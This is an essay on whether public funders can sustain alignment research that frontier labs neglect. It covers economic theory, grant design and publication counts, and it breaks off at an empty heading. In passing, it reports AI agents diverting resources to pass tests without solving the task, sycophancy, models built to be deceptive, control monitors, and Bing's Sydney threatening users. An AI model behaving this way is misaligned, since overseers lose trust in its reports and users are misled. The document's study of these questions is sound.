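# Can public research funders sustain alignment work that commercial labs neglect?

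## Public research funders, alignment research and the meaning of neglect

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, expects today's methods of training and controlling AI to fall short for stronger future systems. Much of the work happens inside frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The labs choose which alignment problems their staff work on, and a problem can matter a great deal to the public without helping anyone ship a product. The obvious candidates to pay for the work the labs leave are public funders, government bodies that pay for research through grants or contracts or by employing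 researchers themselves.

### One example with a market and one without

After its first round of training, a language model predicts how a text continues. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. To turn the model into an assistant, developers ask people to compare its outputs and mark the better ones. They then usually train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make highly rated outputs more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) trace RLHF to safety research, but see its largest benefit in making models more useful, because they respond sensibly to what the user asked. RLHF also helps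 companies avoid some of the embarrassment of an abusive chatbot. Governments don't have to pay for this work, because companies have commercial reasons to do it. The forum essay *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* argues that competition requires the major labs to use RLHF, however much or little they care about alignment.

One point of comparison is a mathematical theory of when good behavior in training carries over to new situations. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, explains that developers can check a model on only a finite number of inputs, and that infinitely many functions match on those inputs but differ elsewhere. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a cow detector trained only on cows in grassy fields. It may have learned to look for grass, so it does well until it is shown a cow on sand.

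Their proposal is to write down what people want as a large collection of separate requirements. Each has three parts: a loss function, which measures how badly the model does in a given case; a distribution of cases on which to measure it; and a threshold for how much average loss is acceptable. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cap collisions in rare hazards, so that smooth driving on ordinary roads cannot make up for failure there. The developer trains on some of the requirements and wants to know about the rest. So take the amount by which the model's average loss overshoots each threshold (zero if it does not), square it, and average over requirements. Call the result R. The misalignment gap is then

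G = R(all requirements) − R(training requirements)

and a large positive G means that success in training flattered the model.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing it takes to measure G. With losses on a scale from 0 to 1, their simplest method estimates G to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester draws 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² new requirements, tries the model on 1/ε cases of each, and does the same for an equal number of draws from the training requirements. An error of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 test cases in total, however large the model is. But the tester must be able to draw new requirements at random from everything people care about. How to choose a collection that captures this, and how to predict when the gap will be small, are still open problems.

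Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, attempt that kind of forecast in a toy setting. They trained 108 simple agents to reach colored shapes in small mazes, most of them on one target and then on a second, and recorded which object each agent went for when a maze contained two. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. After adding more agents, they found that a model with only a few parameters could predict such choices well from the training history alone. Using mazes let them vary the training systematically, which nobody can afford to do with a frontier model.

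A lab has some reason to want a theory like this. UK AISI notes that if developers could forecast harmful tendencies, they could intervene before spending money on a training run. But the benefits are uncertain and may be years away, and Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favor techniques that are useful sooner. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million gift to a UK AISI grant fund, OpenAI similarly wrote that conceptual and theoretical ideas "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap".

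### Three ways governments pay for research

Governments fund research through peer-reviewed grants, manager-run programs, and their own institutes. These differ most in who chooses the research question.

With peer-reviewed grants, researchers choose what to study. They write proposals, other researchers in the field judge them, and the agency funds the best-rated ones for a fixed period, usually a few years, without much say in the work during that time. Anyone who wants to continue after that has to compete again. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) works largely in this way.

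The UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives the choice to a program manager instead, whom it calls a "programme director". The manager picks a problem, designs a program around it, selects the projects, and steers or stops them. This is the ARPA model, named after the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, and its managers serve fixed terms. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the teams in one such program, Safeguarded AI. They include specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification.

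A government can also hire researchers directly. UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff study what advanced models can do and how to reduce the risks. Managers set the agenda at an institute like this, so a scientist with an idea has to persuade them rather than a review panel.

In practice, public bodies combine these forms. UK AISI also makes grants to outsiders, after expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals. A UK government press release of July 2025, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists both ARIA and EPSRC's parent body, UK Research and Innovation, among the grant fund's backers.

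### What "neglected" can mean

Neglected research is research whose expected value to society is high relative to the money and people now devoted to it. A worthless topic is therefore not neglected even if nobody studies it, while a topic with five hundred researchers may be badly neglected if it needs five thousand. Estimating a topic's value, unlike counting its researchers, takes judgment, and the people who offer estimates usually have a stake in them. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which sets out UK AISI's grant topics, openly and deliberately favors areas that the institute thinks the AI safety community underrates. Delaney and colleagues, who sorted the labs' papers by topic, did not estimate value and warned funders not to choose projects from their analysis alone.

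People can mean different things when they call a topic neglected, even if they agree on its value. Sometimes they mean that nobody works on it. This is hard to establish, since one overlooked doctoral thesis is enough to refute it, and UK AISI carefully describes the questions it lists as ones where its staff are "not aware of prior work". One of them is how fast a model loses its safety constraints as developers continue training it, and whether mathematics can set an upper limit on that speed. A topic may also have no researchers because everyone who looked into it saw that it led nowhere.

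Much more often, the complaint is that too few people do the research, as with the theory of how good behavior carries over. People are working on that theory. Besides the two papers above, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, derive an exact condition for when a system can learn from data alone to pick good responses. They also remark that alignment remains poorly understood from the standpoint of statistical learning. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 to pursue alignment theory, says the field has no large organization with that focus. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, a post about a philanthropic grant, describes relevant research as happening "at academic speed or in small nonprofits". Both posts come from organizations that gain if readers agree, which is a reason to discount their claims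 somewhat.

How severe the shortage of alignment researchers is depends on whom one counts. Statistical learning theory is an established academic field, and if all of it counts as alignment research, the shortage more or less disappears. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, found this way of counting odd, because a huge part of academia studies animals and it would be weird to conclude that animal welfare is not neglected. It is probably sensible to count work from neighboring fields only when it answers an alignment question, rather than whenever it might.

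A topic can also look abandoned because labs work on it but do not publish. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from a topic nobody is working on. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why labs might not publish. A result might help a competitor build a better model, show attackers how to get around a defense, or interest a foreign government, or the researchers might not have felt like writing the paper. Public funding for the same work may have low additionality, meaning that much of the research would have happened without the grant. The funding can still be worthwhile if it lets others check and use something that only one company knew.

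In the remaining sense of neglect, the labs do the work, but only for their own products. OpenAI holds that responsible development requires a good deal of alignment work done alongside building and deploying models. Such work can make the next release behave better without showing why the method succeeds, or whether it would succeed on another company's model or a far more capable one. Resolution criticizes most lab approaches as reactive because they work but give no principled insight into when they will fail. By this standard, even RLHF is partly neglected, although no major lab ignores it.

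### What it takes to sustain research

Paying for a neglected topic once is fairly easy, but sustaining it requires a funder to meet three tests. The first is that the money must outlast one round. A three-year grant will cover a doctorate or a couple of junior researchers, but somebody then has to fund the people who take up the results. This is a live concern in alignment. According to *The Alignment Project*, the website of UK AISI's grant fund, the first round awarded over £27 million and a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects other academic grants to follow.

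Sustaining alignment work also depends on keeping researchers in the field. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and two members of the institute's alignment team. This is a loss for the institute but may not be one for alignment theory, since they plan to continue working on much the same problems. Researchers count as staying here if they keep working on a problem after moving to a nonprofit or a university, and as leaving if they join a lab and drop it.

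Last, the work has to keep its direction. A group can keep its budget and staff and still drift into other work, most likely whatever the labs find urgent that year. Resolution gives this as a reason for staying independent. It thinks researchers who join a lab to try something different find it hard to resist urgent near-term safety work, and it worries that its own researchers could drift the same way. A change of course counts as drift if a team drops an approach because the grants, computing power and jobs were all elsewhere, but not if it does so because a key conjecture turned out to be false. Outsiders may struggle to tell which of the two happened.

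### Two questions and the evidence for them

Whether public funders can sustain neglected alignment research depends on two questions. The first is which ways of structuring programs, choosing proposals and judging results have kept research going when governments backed work that industry passed over. The second is whether those lessons transfer to a field where private companies employ much of the talent and control the most capable models. In a field such as plant biology, the companies that hire the best students do not normally also control the facilities that publicly funded researchers need.

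The evidence is uneven, and the most rigorous studies are of other sciences. These are randomized experiments, and natural experiments in which chance or an administrative rule decided who got the money, and they can separate the effect of funding from the quality of the people who receive it. Case histories follow a decision through to its results in more detail than any experiment can, but historians write more readily about programs that worked. Economic theory can show, under certain assumptions, which research a profit-seeking company would leave undone, but not how much of it there is. Counts of papers, staff and budgets concern alignment directly, but they don't isolate what a funder caused, and paper counts miss work the labs don't publish. The records of alignment programs are even more relevant to the question, but the programs are young and the funders wrote most of the records.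 Researchers' own testimony covers things that nobody has counted, though it comes largely from people who have a grant or want one.

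## Economic theory: which research companies leave undone and which funding terms reward exploration

A company that pays for research bears the whole cost and often keeps only part of the benefit. Two economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built the standard case for public research funding on this observation. Richard Nelson noted in a 1959 paper on basic science that a successful project often has practical uses in many fields, while the company that paid for it may work in only one. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow treated research as the production of information and asked whether a competitive market would produce enough of it.

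Arrow argued that a free market invests too little in research. Information costs a lot to find and little to copy, so society gets the most use out of it when it is free, but then nobody earns anything by finding it. It is also hard to charge everyone who benefits. If tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, every manufacturer who needs such a metal gains, as does the chemist who goes on to test related metals, but no patent law could make all of them pay. Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to buy it. Companies also struggle to keep their findings secret, because employees take what they know to their next job. Research is risky as well, and nearly impossible to insure, because a company insured against failure has less reason to succeed.

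Arrow expected the shortfall to be largest in basic research, whose results serve only as inputs to other research. A company can usually profit from such a result only by keeping others from using it, which slows everyone's work. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies not guided by profit and loss, have to pay for some research.

Risk is probably the weakest of these reasons for frontier labs. Arrow noted that a large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, and a few theorists cost a lab very little compared with a training run. Who benefits from the theorists' findings matters more.

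### What a lab gains from an alignment result

When a result makes a lab's product more reliable, the lab captures much of the benefit through its own sales, and it can keep its training data and methods private. RLHF is the obvious example, but Delaney and colleagues see similar incentives elsewhere. A model that behaves well on unusual inputs can be used where the stakes are higher, and one that makes fewer false statements can open new markets. Reliability also helps a company avoid incidents like the one at the launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, when an alter ego called Sydney threatened users.

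A general theory is much harder to profit from. If a lab worked out when good behavior in training carries over to new situations, every other lab could use the answer, and publishing it would give it to them for free. Keeping it secret would shut out the mathematicians who might improve it, and it would still leak gradually as staff left. Patents, where they are available, protect the company at the expense of research. *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006) describes patent holders who used their rights over scientific findings to keep competing researchers out.

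Labs have even less reason to look for a safer-by-design replacement for deep learning, the method behind today's models. Delaney and colleagues doubt that such work will soon make systems more useful. Arrow's analysis of monopoly suggests another obstacle. If a monopolist earns P from an old method and would earn P′ from a much better one, inventing the better one is worth only P′ − P to the monopolist, while an outside inventor could gain the full P′. Frontier labs compete with one another, so none is a monopolist in this sense, but a successful replacement would undercut the business each has built on deep learning.

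Some results could hurt the lab that finds them. Researchers sometimes build a model with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to see whether safety training removes it. Delaney and colleagues think publicity about such work could alarm people and bring on regulation. The work could also show that the company knew of a danger, which would make a court more likely to find it negligent after an accident. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly argues that labs may avoid studying or publicizing anything about products already in use that would hurt sales or their treatment by regulators. It points to lawsuits such as those against the chatbot company Character.AI over self-harm among teenagers. These lawsuits allege harm, but they don't show which studies a company decided not to do.

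Safety testing is a mixed case. Labs want tests that reassure customers and regulators, and Delaney and colleagues worry that labs will design tests that are too easy to pass. Public money can therefore be useful even where labs are already active, because it pays for tests by people with no stake in whether the model passes.

Even a lab whose results no one could copy would spend too little on preventing harm to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or that falls on people outside the transaction. One example is an accident caused by several companies' AI systems interacting, where it may be unclear whom to blame.

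### What labs will pay for anyway

Companies have some commercial reason to invest in safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that making a product safer makes it better, which can be profitable. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how far this incentive goes when one company supplies a model to several competing businesses. For example, competing travel agencies might use a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Each agency suffers when its chatbot errs, and each can pay for extra safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on this training than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees bring in only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Tsoy's analysis covers errors that more training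 data can reduce and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies that hand computing power to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task the owner never wanted, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Prices limit this diversion to some extent. As diversion makes useful AI work scarcer, companies hire fewer people, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful work earns more profit. The agents also value profit, so they have a reason to divert less. But diversion also raises the probability of a loss that hits the whole economy. One company among thousands hardly affects that probability, so no owner pays to reduce it.

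Pinter shows that people can be better off if all companies together move a little spending from AI capacity to verification (checks on what the agents do). Pinter also asked frontier models for plausible values for the equations, and their central answers implied little diversion and little added danger from shared risk. These results offer little reassurance, because the values are guesses by the kind of system under study.

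How careful a lab is may also depend on what it fears most. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric on companies that could go bankrupt. Such a company may take more care than is efficient if the main threat is the cost of an accident, but it takes too little if the main threat is poor profits. A lab more afraid of falling behind than of being sued would therefore take too little care.

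Labs also act for reasons other than profit. OpenAI's gift to UK AISI's grant fund pays for research that its competitors can read, which is hard to explain except as public spirit or good publicity. The theory therefore predicts gaps only in some parts of alignment, namely general theory, alternatives to the methods labs already sell, unwelcome evidence, and protection for people who are not customers.

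### Why exploration needs time and tolerance

A public funder that has found such a gap still has to decide how long to fund a project and what to do if it fails. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies which terms lead people who are rewarded for results to try something new.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. A known research method yields 1 in each of two periods. A new method has a 0.2 chance of working. If it works, it yields 4 in each period. If it fails, it yields 0, and the researcher returns to the known method for the second period. Over one period the new method is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1. Over two periods it is worth

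0.2 × (4 + 4) + 0.8 × (0 + 1) = 2.4

compared with 2 for the known method. Trying the new method costs something in the first period, but the researcher learns whether it works and can use that knowledge in the second.

Now suppose the funder reviews everyone after one period and ends the grants of those with nothing to show. A researcher who tries the new method then has a four in five chance of losing the grant before they can return to the known method. This makes the new method worth only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, less than the 2 from the known method, so the researcher does better to stick with the known one. Reviewing after one period therefore prevents worthwhile work, often by deterring researchers from starting it.

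Arrow's problem makes this worse. In the same example, if the chance of success is only 0.1, a researcher working alone expects 1.7 from the new method, and a lab that keeps only its own gains will not try it. But suppose nine other researchers can copy a success in the second period. Together, the ten can expect 22.4 if one of them tries the new method and 20 if nobody does.

In Manso's model, the funder also sees only success or failure and cannot tell which method the researcher used, or whether the researcher did any work at all. Paying for early success then discourages exploration, because the known method is more likely to produce it. The cheapest contract that produces exploration pays nothing for a first success on its own. It pays for two successes in a row, and for a success that follows a failure. Someone who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than someone who succeeds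 and then fails. If the new method is unlikely to succeed, the contract may even pay for an early failure, because that is then better evidence of having tried something new than two successes are.

A series of short contracts cannot reproduce these terms, and in some cases it cannot get people to explore at all. For a research funder, the closest equivalent of Manso's contract is probably a long grant with renewal based on the whole record. Researchers still need prompt feedback when the funder tolerates failure, because they have to know that an approach has failed before they can drop it.

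Manso also does not conclude that funders should never stop a project. The threat of losing funding discourages idleness as well as experiments, and which effect matters more depends on the researcher. Idleness is probably the smaller problem among people who took up alignment because they worry about AI. Manso developed the model largely with executives and their stock options in mind, although he and two colleagues also tested the idea on biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

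### Additionality and displacement

Even excellent terms achieve little if additionality is low, meaning that someone else would have paid for the same work. Suppose a government gives £1 million to a project that had a 70 percent chance of getting the same sum from a lab or a donor. On average, the grant adds only £300,000 of research to that project and frees £700,000 of private money for other uses. A donor might spend the freed money on another neglected alignment project, in which case the public has lost little, but a lab might spend it on more computing power for its next product.

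The US Congress wrote a version of this test into law when it told ARPA-E, the energy department's agency on the ARPA model, to work in areas that industry was unlikely to enter because of technical and financial uncertainty (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018, *Funding Breakthrough Research*). The instruction is sensible but hard to follow. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, and applicants have an incentive to say that no one else would fund them. Bad projects are also among the least likely to find another backer.

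The prospect of public funding can change labs' behavior before any grant is made. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how companies become less careful when they assume the state will rescue them after a disaster. Labs that expect governments to pay for awkward safety research have a similar reason not to do it themselves. Grants can also produce little extra research if they mostly raise the salaries of the few people who can do the work.

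Public research can also attract private money. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing, stresses that open, exploratory research guides and complements companies' applied work. A good public theory of how training generalizes might lead labs to do more testing, because they would learn more from each test.

Successful safety research can cause a different kind of displacement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that race one another while sharing the risk of catastrophe. When a given amount of safety work becomes more effective, the labs raise the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50 to 61 percent, and the faster race cancels part of the benefit. Similarly, if every lab has to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, the labs put all the rest into racing. Risk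 still falls in both cases. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a safety advance may reduce risk by less than expected when labs can respond by racing faster.

Grants are one remedy for underinvestment, and regulation may be another. *Position* (2025) starts from Arrow's argument and proposes that governments require frontier labs to release small models that imitate their large ones, so that outsiders can study them. It estimates that this would cost a lab one extra training run. If that is right, such a rule might produce some kinds of research more cheaply than a grant program.

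### How governments fail

Showing that companies underinvest does not show that governments will do better. Nelson came to think that his early work relied too much on market failure, because saying that one institution works badly does not explain why another works well. His 1959 paper did offer one positive argument for public research, that universities and public laboratories are more used to making their findings public.

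Azoulay and colleagues point out that politicians decide whether to keep a research program before anyone can measure how often it produces one-in-a-thousand ideas. An official who needs results before an election is in much the same position as the reviewer who checks results after one period. Priorities also change with governments. In the years after 2001, under a new director, the US defense research agency DARPA halved the share of its money that went to academic researchers, although its total funding stayed constant. According to Burrows's *Reverse Sputnik*, the second Trump administration terminated or froze over 7,800 research grants in its first year. Such changes are a serious problem for Manso's remedy, which requires a funder that can keep a long-term commitment, because most governments find it hard to bind their successors.

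Officials may also avoid risk, because a failed project is visible and brings blame, while a breakthrough they declined to fund goes unnoticed. Charles Hitch, another RAND economist, argued that governments shy away from risky invention and centralize too much. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, he described a change in how the US military bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense and the Air Corps flew them. Later the Air Force chose from drawings. Companies promised too much, the Air Force tended to favor the most optimistic designs, and it then depended on a single supplier with no competitor left. Funders choosing among grant proposals in alignment theory also have to judge plans rather than results. It helps to follow Arrow's advice to begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as information comes in.

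The people who receive public money can also come to influence how governments spend it. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, says postwar American science funding originated with Vannevar Bush, who ran the country's wartime research. It says he urged the government to keep paying in peacetime because he feared losing the scientists he had recruited. That motive is a reason to check his argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Such influence could be a particular danger in alignment because the field is small. Many of the people qualified to judge a proposal will have applied for similar grants or will work at a lab with an interest in the result. A panel that excluded all of them might not understand the proposals.

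Public funding can still succeed despite these problems. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of biomedical researcher Terence Kealey's case against government science funding, accepts part of his case but cites enormous payoffs from public research in agriculture. It adds that drug companies rely heavily on publicly funded knowledge.

### Numbers that theory cannot supply

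Whether a particular grant is worthwhile depends on quantities that no model provides. In the example above, cutting the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1 made the new method not worth trying for a researcher working alone. Nobody knows the odds for an alignment theory that precisely. Nelson thinks that he and Arrow did not take this kind of uncertainty seriously enough, because inventors often fail even to imagine what will happen, let alone assign it a probability. Arrow hoped that governments could learn from past rates of return, and cited a study of hybrid corn. Corn sells at a known price, but there is no similar record of the value of a disaster that alignment research prevents.

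The theory also does not set the length of a period. If it takes ten years to find out whether an alignment idea works and dangerous systems arrive in five, there may be no second period, and the patient funder will have paid 1 for something worth 0.8. A funder who expects powerful AI soon should therefore prefer projects that can fail quickly, even if slower ones look more valuable in theory.

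## Publication counts and researchers' testimony: what alignment work the labs leave out

If the economic argument is right, labs should publish plenty of research that makes their models more reliable, and little on general theory, alternatives to deep learning or anything that might embarrass them. Counts of published papers can roughly test this. People who have worked in the labs can describe some of what the counts leave out, though some of them now want funding for the research they say is missing.

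### Three labs up to 2024

Delaney and colleagues collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the three and whose title contained certain safety terms. They put each of the 80 qualifying papers in the best-fitting of 11 categories.

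Thirty-one papers were on making better use of human feedback in training. Another 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's weights into concepts people can understand. Ten were on robustness, meaning acceptable behavior on strange or hostile inputs, and nine were on safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. These four categories made up 86 percent of the total. Power-seeking and honesty had three papers each. Safety by design had two, and so did unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model. One paper was on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a bad trait. No papers were on multi-agent safety (the risks when AI systems interact) or on control, meaning methods meant to stop a model doing harm even if it is trying to.

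This is roughly what the theory predicts, except for interpretability, whose commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than incentives common to all companies. If so, a change of strategy at one company could reduce the work in an area that looks well covered.

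Delaney and colleagues expected multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design to progress slowly without outside money. Control also had no papers, but they left it out, presumably because they thought labs would come to want it, which has happened. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining UK AISI, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that no developer had control measures in place when the institute began studying them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed control monitors.

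Even in 2024, a lab with a count of zero could still be doing relevant work. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for whether AI agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues knew of this work, but their rules excluded it, for instance because a paper's title lacked the right keywords or its first author worked elsewhere.

### Wider counts from 2025 and 2026

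*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* added Meta and Microsoft to the three labs and compared the five companies with six American universities. It started from 9,439 papers on generative AI written between January 2020 and March 2025. Keyword searches and a language model narrowed these to 1,178 on safety and reliability, which a model then sorted into eight categories. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing. They wrote little about governance or the risks of products already in use, and the study calls research on the safety of AI agents "notably absent".

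The same study searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the university papers matched. Most of this gap has little to do with alignment. But the search also covered reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and sycophancy, in which a model produces the answers users want to hear. Reward hacking, sycophancy, persuasion and addictive design together accounted for only six company papers, after adjustment for shared authorship. A search of titles and abstracts will miss some relevant papers, so six is probably too low.

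Two counts from 2026 cover the whole field rather than the labs. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 safety papers. Of these, 72 percent were on interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Nineteen were on multi-agent safety, three on model organisms and two on control.

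Silva also found 37 papers on agent foundations, a branch of theory that tries to define ideas such as agency and intelligence mathematically. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent as the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year. These shares correspond to about six papers in the first year and eight in the last, so work on the subject continued but hardly grew.

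*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* applied similar methods to 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, from 2019 into 2026. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 45 were on multi-agent safety, 27 on agent foundations, nine on control and five on model organisms. The two counts share many papers, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent counts would be.

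Totals depend heavily on what counts as safety. Both of these counts put safety at about 6 percent of accepted papers in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026), covering a similar group of conferences, put it at about 12 percent and found that information hazards made up the largest share. The ranking of topics within one count is more informative than a comparison of totals across counts.

Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the 2,328 papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Together that is at most about a tenth of the total, so academics, who don't have a product to sell, have left much the same gaps as the labs. One reason may be that conference reviewers like results they can compare. Silva found that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, and a new definition of agency is hard to score automatically. A public funder that simply pays for more academic safety research may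 get more interpretability and red-teaming.

### Work that nobody outside can see

All of these counts miss unpublished work, and they can also miss public work that appears in an unexpected place. For *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, Lennart Finke had a model judge, from titles alone, whether 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers were about safety. The share at Anthropic appeared to be falling steadily. A commenter then pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. One of the posts there is about replicating a model organism, a kind of work that hardly appears in conference counts.

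Another commenter pointed out that labs publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so an outsider cannot calculate what fraction of a lab's research is about safety. Better searching cannot fix this, because the calculation would take internal data on staff and computing power.

Labs also withhold some kinds of research more than others. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is even less neglected than their count suggests, because labs may withhold work that could help attackers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found a steep fall in DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, which may reflect competition as well as the company's turn toward its Gemini products. Finke adds, based on personal contacts, that safety researchers at DeepMind have more trouble than their counterparts elsewhere getting resources or permission to publish.

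A low publication count is better evidence of neglect when a lab has little to gain from secrecy. This is probably true of agent foundations, since competitors and attackers could use almost none of that work soon. For methods that improve products, outsiders can only guess whether a low count reflects neglect or secrecy.

### Irving's case for independent research

Former insiders can describe some of what publication counts miss. When Irving left DeepMind in 2023, he thought most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside a lab, which has the scale and the access to frontier models. He now calls that view "a bad take". In *Reflections on AISI* he argues that safety work at AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of the available strategies, and that outside organizations might supply the strategies that work.

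Irving's first explanation is comparative advantage. Some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs reinforcement learning at full scale, or white-box access (the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal activity) to the most capable models. People who do this work every day easily come to believe it matters most. He also blames cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink". These causes could narrow a lab's program even without commercial pressure, and even if the lab sincerely wanted to cover every important approach.

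Irving wrote this as he was leaving government to found Resolution, a nonprofit that hoped to raise $100–150 million at first and perhaps ten times as much later, so he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Resolution's launch post says that safety research at the labs has collapsed into "too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Irving's experience inside a lab also ended in 2023. But he changed his mind after working in both a lab and government, and he acknowledges that no single bet in his new portfolio is very likely to work.

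Besides complaining that lab methods are reactive, the founders argue that different branches of theory can fill one another's gaps. One method they want to study is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. A theorist might prove that the best strategies in this game are safe, but the proof is useless if ordinary training never leads the systems to those strategies. Learning theory addresses whether it does, while debate itself draws on complexity theory. Separate groups tend to work on the two, and Resolution wants to put them in the same building.

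Resolution also aims for asymptotic guarantees, proofs that the chance of unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to change that. It plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions, then make alignment practice match those assumptions as closely as it can.

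Labs could reasonably reply that theory has not earned a larger share of their money. Resolution itself says that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how anyone does deep learning at frontier scale. Delaney and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years a leading advocate of agent foundations, moved away from that research because it doubted results would come in time. Public funding for the field may still be worthwhile, because the cost is small and success would matter a great deal, but low paper counts alone don't show that it is.

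### What the labs say

The labs do not really deny the gap. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment but that no single organization can ensure advanced AI is safe. UK AISI lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as backers of its grant fund. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new nonprofit and its "under-resourced research bets". In *Import AI 461*, he considers the labs' approach more or less fine for current systems, since the industry has learned to spot failures and work on them. He thinks better techniques are needed before AI systems build large parts of their successors.

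Resolution also accepts that people with close access to frontier models are best placed to solve some problems. The disagreement is over how much of alignment consists of these problems. Clark's distinction suggests that the answer depends on timing, because monitoring and fixing problems as they arise belongs in a lab with live products, while research on failures that have not happened yet can start elsewhere.

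Seven outside experts gave a harsher assessment when they graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, the domain that includes technical safety research. The reviewers questioned the reliance on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The grade also covers a company's strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside research, so it doesn't measure the research alone. Still, the low grades suggest that companies can research an area extensively without solving the main problem.

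### A public funder's list

The UK AI Security Institute's grant fund shows where one public funder sees the gaps. Its first cohort has 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. The first is control, which labs now use but on which the counts show little published work. Under these goals, the institute lists questions for specialists in different disciplines, running roughly from theory to experiment.

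Learning theory is one of those disciplines, and none of the main counts gives it its own category. A paper on how training generalizes might fall under alignment theory or not count as safety research at all. The counts therefore can't show whether learning theory for alignment is neglected, and the claim that it is rests mostly on testimony. The institute's agenda and Resolution's launch post both describe it as neglected, but some of the same people are behind both, so the second source adds little independent support.

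The list is not purely a guide to what labs avoid. It refers applicants to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's own lists of problems for more ideas. According to the list, some areas get more detail largely because staff and their collaborators have worked on them, and the extra detail should not be taken as a sign of importance.

### A lab that pays outsiders

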